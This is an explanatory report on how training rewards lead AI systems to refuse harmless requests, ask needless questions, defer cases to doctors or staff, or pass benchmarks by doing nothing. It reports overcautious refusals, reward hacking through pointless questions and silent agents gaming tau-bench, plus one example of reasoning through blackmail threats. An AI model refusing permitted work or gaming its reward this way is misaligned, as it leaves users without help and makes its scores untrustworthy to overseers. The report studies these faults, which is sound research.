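A reward model trained on human judgements can favor non-answers without anyone intending it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early Anthropic chat assistant that often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers traced this to the crowdworkers who compared replies for training, because they had rewarded evasiveness when the request was harmful. Anthropic wrote in a later policy memo that models trained on such ratings can end up more harmless than helpful.

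To see how this spreads, consider how a reward model learns. It sees pairs of replies to the same prompt and gives each a score, r. Training fits the scores so that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the S-shaped function from the analysis of abstention collapse.

If raters choose a refusal over a harmful answer 88% of the time, the reward model should score the refusal about 2 points higher. The comparison doesn't record why they chose it, so the reward model might learn that harmful requests call for refusals, or that apologies and warnings score well. Both rules fit the ratings on harmful requests equally well, but the second also rewards the chat model for refusing harmless requests.

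Anthropic responded by replacing human judgements of harmlessness with those of an AI that follows written principles, called a constitution. It wanted an assistant that still declines unethical requests but always engages with them and explains why it declines. The researchers also told human raters to prefer less evasive replies. They counted evasiveness as a fault because it makes an assistant less transparent and less helpful, though they acknowledged that it can be a virtue in some contexts.

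This fault is now usually called *over-refusal*. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test for it, defines it as refusing to give a helpful response even though a safe and plausible answer is possible. One example is refusing to answer a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods so they can watch for them.

### Refusing to talk about chinchillas

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, treat overly cautious replies as a form of reward hacking. They trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against reward models built from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, Llama2-7B refused to give information about chinchillas as pets, to say whether cars from Japan or South Korea hold more value, and to explain how to put out food for wild deer. The refusals went on for paragraphs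 and urged the user to seek mental health support.

The same model had answered all three questions before reinforcement learning, so it was capable of answering them. This comparison works much like a forced-answer test and suggests that the reward caused the refusals. A KL anchor also prevented all three refusals. This fits Che and colleagues' account of abstention collapse only if the anchor acts early, before the model has almost stopped giving answers.

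InfoRM, proposed by Miao and colleagues, changes the reward model itself. The model compresses each reply into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from that list alone. It is trained to make the list predict which reply people prefer while keeping as little other information as possible. This is meant to discard features such as length or apologetic wording, which accompany high ratings but don't cause them.

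The compressed lists turned out to be useful for detection as well. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label a reply as hacked if it was badly repetitive, strayed far from the question, or refused a general question out of misplaced concern about safety. The hacked replies lay far from those of the starting model. To measure how far, they used the *Mahalanobis distance*,

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

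where s is the list of numbers for one reply, and μ and Σ are the average and the covariance of the starting model's replies. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a direction where normal replies vary little. A developer can then track the share of replies that are significant outliers and stop training when it jumps. The developer can also subtract γ × D from the reward, so that unusual replies earn less. A γ of 0.1 worked best.

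GPT-4 judged Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM better than the version trained with an ordinary reward model on 64% of prompts from the harmlessness set, and worse on 8%. When the ordinary version also had a KL anchor, InfoRM won only 35% and lost 28%. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM won 30% and lost 38% against the KL-anchored version, but adding the distance penalty to InfoRM put it ahead, with 34% won and 27% lost.

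These figures measure overall quality, and GPT-4's label combines excess caution with repetition and irrelevance, so the evidence on over-refusal in particular consists mostly of examples. In one example that is a little awkward for the method, a user asked whether the assistant had a lot of sex, and the model trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty refused, condemned abusive behavior and advised the user to seek help. Miao and colleagues praise this as a strong ethical response, though "No, I'm an AI" would have answered the question. Measuring distance from the starting model also can't reveal needless refusals if that model already produces many of them.

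### Refusals that the developer wanted

Some needless refusals are not reward hacking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how Llama 2's chat models became known for refusing harmless questions because of single words. For instance, a model asked how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer might warn about the serious consequences. The book attributes this behavior mainly to the guidelines for the training data, in which developers chose how to balance safety against other abilities. It also mentions deployment settings such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On this view, developers should fix the problem by changing the data.

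*EVOREFUSE* (2025) points to a different fault, which it calls shortcut learning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode with flavor" at a party, those two expressions influenced its reply far more than the rest of the sentence did. This is compatible with reward hacking, since a reward model can learn the same shortcut and pass it on to the chat model. But a chat model can also learn it from examples of refusals, without any reward.

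Commercial motives may also contribute to over-refusal. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), a qualitative study, describes a model that claimed to be unable to perform tasks in policy-sensitive areas, although it managed comparable tasks elsewhere. The study attributes this to reward signals rather than missing knowledge, and raises the possibility that some of these refusals protect the company more than the user.

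If the developer wanted the refusals, they aren't reward hacking under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because the score matches the developer's aim, though users may still be worse off. The comparison with the starting model can't show whether the developer wanted them. In Miao and colleagues' chinchilla case, it is fairly clear that the developer didn't, since it is hard to imagine a policy against discussing chinchillas.

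OpenAI's account supports the policy explanation for at least some refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that the company's earlier rules required models to refuse any prompt that closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. They consider this appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 but too crude for later ones. The new rules depend on whether a reply would make harm materially easier, so they allow a general overview of how car thieves work.

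### Scoring the reply instead of the request

OpenAI's earlier training rewarded its models for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. This made the decision depend heavily on wording. The reasoning model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework material at a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details.

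For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues switched to *safe-completions*, which score the reply itself. One grader gives it a safety score s and another a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. A model can be rewarded for helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. On the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give specific figures but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

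To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior, some of which were harmless.

| Comparison | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
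|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training / safe-completions | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

The remaining safety failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies could have done moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

How much over-refusal fell is harder to tell, because these scores measure helpfulness, not refusal rates. In an automated evaluation on about 9,000 prompts, the controlled model gained most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets 1 point on that scale and a refusal with safety information gets 2, so much of this gain probably reflects better refusals. The gain on harmless requests was small. The biological set is more informative about over-refusal because it includes harmless prompts that look risky.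 On that set, helpfulness rose by about half a point in the controlled pair, with no loss of safety.

The formula can also reward a politer form of over-refusal, in which the model redirects the user instead of answering. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, and a redirection to safe alternatives has a helpfulness of 0.6 and is perfectly safe. The full answer then earns more only if its safety score is above 0.6. For a question about chinchillas, the safety score should be 1, so answering earns more. But if the safety grader gives a harmless computing answer 0.5 because it contains the word "kill", the model earns more by redirecting the user. The redirection's helpfulness score thus has the same effect as an explicit reward for abstaining. If this inference from the formula is right, safe-completions depend on a safety grader that isn't overcautious.

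*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more limited approach. It steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses, so needless refusals become less frustrating but remain just as common.

### Rewarding unsafe thoughts and safe answers

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, June 2026) attributes over-refusal to how models reason before they answer. Kim and Kumar gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, but when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made, so it can't help with a request that has both a harmful and an innocent reading.

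On harmful prompts, the method rewards more harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and safer final answers. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness, and one of the two graders specifically checks for refusals. Without the harmless prompts, the model could refuse everything, because a refusal always counts as a safe answer.

Adding the two rewards together and applying the sum to the whole reply didn't work well. The answers soon became as safe as they could get, and the model could then raise its reward only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. Kim and Kumar then skipped training examples whose answers were already fully safe, but the reasoning became less harmful instead of more. The version that worked applies the reward for safety only to the answer and the reward for harmfulness only to the reasoning.

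The table compares the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR-1.5B, with two models trained from the same starting point on the same data. The combined score is the quadratic mean of how often the model withstood attacks designed to extract harmful answers and how often it complied with harmless prompts that look harmful. The last two columns show how safe the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, when an attacker had written the start of the model's reasoning.

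| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score | ClearHarm prompts | Fortress prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole reply | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Both rewards, applied separately (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

TARS-7B, an earlier safety-trained model more than four times as large, has a combined score of 0.909. A quadratic mean penalizes a low rate only lightly, so a model that withstood every attack by refusing everything would still get 0.71. But neither rate can be above 1, so SEAR-1.5B's score of 0.930 requires both of its rates to be at least 0.85, which means it refused at most about 15% of the harmless test prompts. The combined score doesn't show how much of SEAR-1.5B's lead over the other two models came from fewer refusals and how much from better safety.

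An obvious drawback of the method is that the model writes out harmful plans before it declines to help. In one published example, it works through how to blackmail someone, including which threats to make, and then refuses. A developer who deployed such a model would have to hide its reasoning from users. Kim and Kumar suggest that exploring the most harmful path may not be the best way to resolve an ambiguous request, and that a different reward for the reasoning could work better.

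## Assistants rewarded for asking questions

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask instead of refusing or guessing. Asking is a mild form of deferral because the user settles one point and the assistant does the rest, whereas an agent that transfers a case to human staff or reports a task as broken stops working on it. A question resolves a real ambiguity when different replies would lead the assistant to do different things and it can't find the answer on its own. For example, an assistant that has to book "a flight next week" needs to know the day.

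If developers reward an assistant for asking questions, it can also earn the reward with less useful ones. It can ask for something the user has already said, or something it could look up. It can ask a broad question, such as "Could you tell me more?", that draws a long reply. It can also ask the user to do work it could do itself, such as writing a script that reproduces a bug.

### When a question is worth its cost

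Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three costs of asking: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust it loses by asking too often. An ideal agent, in their view, asks when the expected value of the information is greater than these costs. They leave a full formula to future work, but a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose a task is worth V to the user and a question costs the user c. With probability h the reply helps, which raises the chance of success by d. Asking is then worthwhile when

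h × d × V > c.

Suppose success on a task is worth 10, asking a question subtracts 1, and a helpful reply raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. If h is the probability that the reply is helpful, asking is worth 3h − 1 on average, so the assistant should ask when h is above one third. Asking gains 0.5 on average if h is 0.5, but loses 0.4 if h is 0.2, as it might be when the assistant already has most of what it needs.

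Now suppose the training reward includes these costs and benefits but adds a bonus for every question.

| Bonus per question | Asking pays when h is above | Reward for a question with h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 17% | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1.5 | always pays | +1.1 |

With a bonus of 0.5, asking the question with h = 0.2 raises the assistant's reward but leaves the user worse off, which is reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition. With a bonus of 1.5, even a pointless question adds 0.5 to the assistant's reward, and 20 of them add as much as completing the task.

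Giving the bonus only when the reply helps is safer. A pointless question then still loses 1, and a bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold only from 33% to 29%. But somebody has to judge which replies helped. A designer can also create the same problem without a bonus, because leaving the penalty for asking out of the reward has the same effect as adding a bonus of equal size.

### A free allowance of questions

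Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated household robot with such an allowance. A user asks for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot has to work out which one by asking yes-or-no questions about appearance, location or size. It earns 10 points for success, 2.5 for each subgoal and up to 1 in total for useful questions. It loses 0.01 points per step and 0.05 for each question over its allowance. Once it has asked as many useful questions as the task requires, further questions earn no bonus.

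The tightest budget was the minimum number of questions needed to identify the object. The table shows results in homes the robot had not seen in training.

| Training | Success | Questions asked, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 33.7% | 0 |
| Reward for subgoals only | 34.9% | 3.8 times |
| Full reward, tightest budget | 89.8% | 2.6 times |

If the robot picked a matching object at random and delivered it perfectly, it would succeed 37.3% of the time, so it needed to ask questions to do better. It asked fewer questions when it was rewarded for useful questions than when it was rewarded for subgoals alone. On unfamiliar tasks that required more questions than those in training, the fully trained robot succeeded 65.2% of the time and asked 2.5 times the minimum number of questions.

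If a task requires two questions and the robot asks five, it loses only 0.15, compared with the 10 it gets for success. The robot therefore went well over even the tightest budget. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained robots that could ask one, two or four questions above the minimum without penalty. The success rate and the number of questions both rose with the budget.

Each question takes the robot one step, which subtracts 0.01 from its reward and delays the final reward. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, or about 0.1 on a reward of 10. A question therefore reduces the robot's total reward by roughly 0.11 within its allowance and 0.16 beyond it. To make up for this, the question must raise the chance of success by about 1.1 percentage points within the allowance or 1.6 beyond it. Since unused questions earn nothing, the robot does best to use its allowance on any question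 that would raise the chance of success by even slightly more than 1.1 points.

The extra questions aren't necessarily gaming, because success rose along with the budget. Whether they were worth asking depends on the user. If an interruption reduces the task's value to a user by 5%, the right penalty on this scale is 0.5, ten times what the robot was given, and it should apply from the first question. Ramrakhya and colleagues treat the budget as a matter of preference, since some users would accept more failures in return for fewer questions.

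### Paying for the information in a reply

A designer can also reward a question according to what the reply changes. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this because GRPO gets no training signal from outcomes when every attempt at a task has the same outcome. Early in training, this happened in 31–42% of groups of attempts on two benchmarks, and in 76–81% on a third, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

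Their method measures information gain in four steps:

1. The agent asks a question, receives a reply and takes its next action.
2. The training program calculates how probable the model finds each token of that action, given the conversation so far.
3. It replaces the reply with "No information found." and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. It averages the differences in log probability and credits the result to the question.

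For a next action of L tokens, the reward is

r = (1/L) × Σ [ln p(token, with the reply) − ln p(token, without it)].

If the reply raises the probability of every token in the agent's next action from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the user only repeats something said earlier, the next action is about as likely without the reply, and the reward is close to 0. The formula should therefore discourage questions that the user has already answered. It does not discourage questions that the agent could have answered with its own tools, because the reply still changes what the agent does next.

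Broad questions are a problem because the formula measures how much a reply changes the agent's next action, not whether the change is useful. "Could you tell me more?" may get a long, detailed reply, which the agent then discusses in its next message. That message would have been unlikely without the reply, so the question scores well even if none of the details matter. Kong and colleagues prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of information gain to succeed at a task with a hidden goal, but gaining that much information doesn't guarantee success.

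To keep questions tied to the task, they add the information score to an ordinary score for the outcome and multiply it by a weight β and a gate

g = σ(−s/T),

where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes in a group and T is a constant. The gate is 0.5 when all attempts have the same outcome and shrinks as the outcomes differ more. If two of five attempts succeed, it is about a quarter with the T used for two of the benchmarks, and practically zero with the T used for customer service.

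Kong and colleagues then checked for gaming by comparing targeted questions, which ask for a specific detail such as an order number, with generic open ones. Because a longer reply might raise the score through its length alone, they also matched targeted and generic questions whose replies had similar lengths and averaged the difference in information gain.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
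|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top-scoring 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top-scoring 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average gain, targeted | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average gain, generic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Length-matched gap (targeted minus generic) | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, matching for length roughly doubled the advantage of targeted questions, from 0.156 to 0.319, so longer replies can't explain it. Without the gate, the advantage disappeared. The difference was slightly negative, but it has no margin of error, so it is weak evidence that generic questions scored higher. Conversations also became longer without the gate, as one would expect if the agent had learned to ask questions for the sake of asking.

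The measured information gain was the same in both cases, so it doesn't favor targeted questions by itself. Task scores support this. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on information gain alone averaged 0.319 across the benchmarks, slightly below its 0.326 before training, while the full method reached 0.481. Performance also fell when Kong and colleagues raised β to 2, above the usual range of 0.1 to 0.5.

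The diagnostic checks only for vague questions. A request for an order number counts as targeted even if the agent could have found the number in a database, so the results don't show whether the agent asked for information it could have looked up.

### Four criteria for a question

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) score the questions themselves. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an incomplete bug report and asks questions before a separate coding agent starts work. During training, another AI model judged each set of questions on four criteria:

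- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or questions about other recent reports.
- Answerability is the share that the complete version of the report answers, which serves as a stand-in for what the user knows.
- Relevance is the average weight of the information requested. Error messages have the highest weight (0.340) and external references the lowest (0.065), based on how well each type of information predicted success.

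The reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity gets nothing for the later criteria. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that this stops the model from gaming one criterion at a time. For example, if a report says that a build failed with exit code 1, the model could ask for the exit code. The user can certainly answer that question, but it is redundant.

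The arithmetic supports them. If one question in a set of three is redundant, the set scores 2/3 for non-redundancy and 1 for answerability. If that question is unanswerable instead, the two scores swap. Exchanging one fault for the other therefore leaves the average unchanged, while dropping the question raises it. Asking only about errors, instead of about errors, implementation and software versions, adds just 0.028 to the reward, but the set loses 0.083 if the judge finds one of the three questions repetitive.

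The experiments are less clear. The table shows results on 250 incomplete bug reports. With complete reports, the coding agent solved 41.6%.

| Questions from | Solved | Answerability | Relevance | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 0.382 | 0.583 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 0.341 | 0.613 | 2.5 |
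| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 0.390 | 0.596 | 2.2 |
| CLARITI with all four scores | 36.8% | 0.373 | 0.622 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 0.580 | 5.1 |

If the criteria restrain one another, removing one should let another rise. Answerability did rise slightly without the relevance score, but relevance fell slightly without the answerability score. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test the model without non-redundancy or diversity, the criteria their argument relies on most to restrain the others. CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, which is good evidence that the whole reward works, but the results are only weak evidence that it works because the criteria restrain one another.

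The sharp drop without the answerability score is also hard to explain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute it to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context. But per report, the version without the score asked about 1.6 questions that failed the answerability test, while GPT-5 asked about 3.2 and did much better.

Even with all four scores, nearly two thirds of CLARITI's questions failed that test, though real users may know more than they wrote in their reports. The reward also doesn't account for how much work an answer takes. One of the paper's examples of a good question asks the user to run a test suite and share the output, which a coding agent can often do itself.

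A reward that penalizes bad questions could also make a model ask too few. On one report, CLARITI asked nothing, but GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, so asking nothing was probably better. There is no sign that CLARITI stopped asking questions more generally, since reinforcement learning doubled the average number of questions.

### Unnecessary and excessive questions

LHAW tests whether agents ask too much. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from well-specified office, coding and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents on these versions with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Removing the tool is much like a forced-answer test, because an agent that succeeds without it didn't need to ask.

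On 20 tool-use tasks where agents in earlier trials had reliably filled the gap themselves, the average success rate of five models was 94% both with and without the tool. On 50 tasks where the missing detail had made agents fail every time, the tool raised success from about 10% to just over 60%. (A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts works.)

An AI judge then labeled the questions. A question is *unnecessary* if the task description already contains the answer, and *redundant* if it repeats an earlier question. The label *excessive cost* applies when an agent asks at least three questions and gains little from them. These three labels all count as over-clarification. A separate label covers questions that the agent could have answered by exploring its environment.

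Among trials in which the agent asked a question, the judge found over-clarification (needless questions) in 38% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 still asked too little in 21% of these trials, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. The training rewards for these released models aren't public, so the figures can't establish whether a reward caused the needless questions.

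Pu and colleagues also divide the improvement in performance by the number of questions. On the tool-use tasks, asking questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. The gain per question was 0.07 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5, so GPT-5.2 asked roughly two and a half times as many questions for the same improvement.

An average like this can hide how little the last questions add. When the prompt described the user as very busy, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 trials, and its partial-credit score rose by 16.7 points. With the original prompt it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points, and with a user who was waiting to help it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions added about 0.11 points per extra question, but going from 186 to 266 added only about 0.03. A designer who penalizes or limits questions should weigh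 the burden of asking another one against the 0.03 figure, not the average of 0.09 over all 266.

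## Handing cases to doctors and customer-service staff

When a system hands a case to a doctor or a customer-service worker, the designer has to decide how to score that case. If the score covers only the cases the system keeps, the system can raise its score by handing off cases it would have handled fairly well.

### A bonus for leaving patients to the doctor

An early example is *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), which trained a policy to choose antibiotics for urinary tract infections. Doctors have to prescribe immediately, but the laboratory test that shows which drugs will work takes several days. The researchers used old records of 15,806 samples from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals. The records included the test results, so the researchers could tell whether each drug would have worked,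 even if the doctor hadn't prescribed it. They trained the policy on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016.

The policy chooses among four drugs. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are first-line drugs. Ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin are second-line drugs, which work more often but should be used sparingly because heavy use makes bacteria resistant. The reward for choosing drug a is

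r(a) = ω × Y(a) + (1 − ω) × (1 − C(a)),

where Y(a) is 1 if the drug works and C(a) is 1 if it is a second-line drug. The weight ω, which was 0.92 in the deferral experiments, sets how much effectiveness matters compared with avoiding second-line drugs.

A fifth action is to defer, which earns

r(defer) = r(the doctor's drug) + λ_defer.

The deferral bonus λ_defer, which is separate from the error penalty λ, ranged from 0 to 0.10. With no bonus, the ideal policy defers when the doctor's expected result is at least as good as its own. With a bonus, it keeps a case only if its own expected result is better by more than λ_defer, so it also defers patients it would have treated slightly better than the doctor.

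The table shows the rewards when λ_defer is 0.10.

| Drug the patient gets | Policy chooses it | Policy defers and the doctor chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| First-line, works | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Second-line, works | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| First-line, doesn't work | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Second-line, doesn't work | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose the policy assigns probability 1 both to a first-line drug working and to the doctor prescribing an effective second-line drug. Treating the patient earns 1.00 and deferring earns 1.02, so the policy defers, and the patient gets the kind of drug that the reward was supposed to discourage. This happens whenever λ_defer is above 1 − ω, which is 0.08 here.

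### A better score and a smaller benefit

Boominathan and colleagues compared the policy with the doctors on the "decision cohort", the patients the policy treats without deferring. As the deferral rate rose from 45% to 85%, the policy's rate of ineffective treatment on these patients went from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points below the doctors' rate.

Deferred patients get whatever the doctor prescribed, so the policy has no advantage on them. Its average benefit over all patients is therefore the share of cases it keeps times its advantage on those cases. This is 0.55 × 2.0, or 1.1 points, at the lower deferral rate and 0.15 × 3.1, or about 0.5 points, at the higher one.

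| | 45% deferred | 85% deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases the policy keeps | about 2,170 | about 590 |
| Fall in ineffective treatment, kept cases | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Fall in ineffective treatment, all cases | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Fall in second-line use, kept cases | 20 points | 29 points |
| Fall in second-line use, all cases | 11 points | 4 points |

The score on kept cases improves by half, but the total benefit falls by more than half. A developer who chose λ_defer based only on that score would pick the policy that helps fewer patients.

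Doctors who get too many computer alerts start to ignore them, which is a good reason to limit the number of cases the policy keeps. The deferral bonus, λ_defer, can represent the harm each alert does. The policy prevents one ineffective prescription for every 50 recommendations at 45% deferral, and one for every 32 at 85%. The extra deferrals are warranted if the bonus matches the actual harm of an alert, but a larger bonus rewards the policy for withholding useful advice, which is gamed abstention under this report's definition.

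A policy trained without the option to defer lowered ineffective treatment from 11.9% to 10.7% and second-line use from 33.6% to 0.9%. The policy that deferred 45% of cases lowered ineffective treatment by about as much but second-line use by much less, though the two policies may have had different values of ω. The drawback of a policy that never defers is that doctors would get a recommendation for every patient.

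### When the expert's time is limited

In *learning to defer*, researchers train models to hand over cases in a way that improves the combined results of the model and the person. This requires estimating how well both the model and the person would do on each case. It also requires a limit on handovers if the person can't take every case.

Suppose a specialist has time for one of two cases. On the hard case, the model has a 50% chance of being right and the specialist 55%. On the easier case, the model has an 80% chance and the specialist 98%.

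| Case handed over | Model's accuracy on the case it keeps | Expected number right, out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Hard case | 80% | 1.35 |
| Easier case | 50% | 1.48 |

Handing over the easier case gives the better combined result, because the specialist adds 18 percentage points on that case and only 5 on the hard one. But a score based on the cases the model keeps favors handing over the hard one. A rule that defers whenever the model's confidence is low would also hand over the hard case.

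With many cases and a fixed number of specialist appointments, the best rule hands over the cases where the specialist adds the most. A designer can get the same result by charging a price c for each handover, so that

r(defer) = r(the expert's decision) − c,

and raising c until the number of handovers fits the time available. This has the opposite sign to the antibiotic bonus. In the hospital, a doctor saw every patient anyway, so deferring took no extra time and the scarce resource was attention to alerts. In customer service, every handover uses staff time, and a bonus for deferring would make the queue longer.

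### An agent that passes by doing nothing

A benchmark can also reward inaction without giving a bonus for it. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy while using tools to look up and change records. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's replies contain any required information.

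Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does never replying. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, scored about 35% on the airline tasks, slightly less than the agent that did nothing, and about 61% on the retail tasks.

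*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) separately found that an empty run passes five of the 115 retail tasks, about 4%. Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite exploit, in which an agent can pass by sending the customer the whole database. This works on 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, where the scorer only checks for a piece of text from the database.

The do-nothing score matters more if a developer uses the benchmark's check as a training reward. Suppose customers ask an agent for a forbidden refund, and the agent grants it 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7, while an agent that never replies would average 1. If every attempt in a GRPO group is either a well-explained refusal or an empty reply, all the attempts get the same reward, so training on that group can't teach the agent to explain its refusals.

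But an agent usually can't tell which requests are impossible before it has looked anything up. Staying silent on every airline task would score 0.38 on average, so it helps only an agent that succeeds on fewer than 38% of them. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on the airline tasks, rewarding them for matching the correct database, and tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its 30-billion-parameter model started at 58.0%, and the best version reached 69.5%, so it hadn't learned to do nothing on every task. In the same comparison, GPT-4.1 nano scored 14%. A model that weak could probably raise its reward by staying silent on every task, though nobody tested this.

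### Corrections to the benchmark

Later audits found many other faults. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having problems in their grading or instructions, and the university now reports its main results on the remaining 26. According to its *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the faulty answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. The benchmark thus penalized some correct refusals while rewarding silence on other tasks. *SABER* (2025) corrected both the airline and retail tasks and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The faults it describes include contradictory booking rules and a customer who asks to pay with "the credit card" when several are on file.

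These repairs don't necessarily stop an empty run from passing, because an impossible request can have a correct answer key. A March 2026 release changed how retail tasks are scored. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that 112 of the 114 retail tasks are now set to combine the database check with statements about the conversation, which a language model judges. But only 40 tasks have such statements, so the other 74 depend on the database check alone. The airline tasks kept their old checks.

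In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes new checks for agent tasks. They tested its checks for τ²-bench on attempts that included empty runs. The system's rules require each check to fail an agent that does nothing, and to rely on the database over the conversation when both bear on a requirement, since an agent can write that it has canceled a booking without doing so. A refusal doesn't change the database, so the check has to use the conversation. It could require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why the change isn't possible.

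The best current agents score far above 38%, so the comparison with GPT-4o is out of date. But an agent's total can still include tasks it would have passed by doing nothing. Reporting a do-nothing baseline alongside the total would make this visible.

### Transferring a customer who insists

Like silence, a transfer to human staff can end an awkward conversation without changing the database, so checking only the database won't distinguish it from a proper refusal.

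*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A simulated customer demanded compensation for a flight. The agent looked up the booking, saw that the flight had already taken place, noted in its reasoning that the policy forbids a refund, and declined. The customer asked "Are you calling me a liar?" and demanded a supervisor. The agent reasoned that further argument was unhelpful and transferred the customer to a person, although its instructions had warned against unnecessary transfers.

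The example comes from a larger test of how agents respond to bad suggestions. In the airline tasks, the customer says that upgrading to business class or canceling the reservation will solve the problem. An ordinary simulated customer drops the idea as soon as the agent advises against it, while a "pedantic" one drops it only after a full explanation. The table shows the success rates of three Gemini models on the airline tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the relative drops that Wu and colleagues report.

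| Model | No bad suggestion | Ordinary customer | Pedantic customer | Pedantic customer, agent warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 44% | 40% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 42% | 40% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 42% | 42% | 76% |

With the ordinary customer, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 86% to 64% and GPT 5.5 fell from 90% to 52%. These drops cover every kind of failure, including agents doing what the customer suggested, so they don't measure how often agents made needless transfers.

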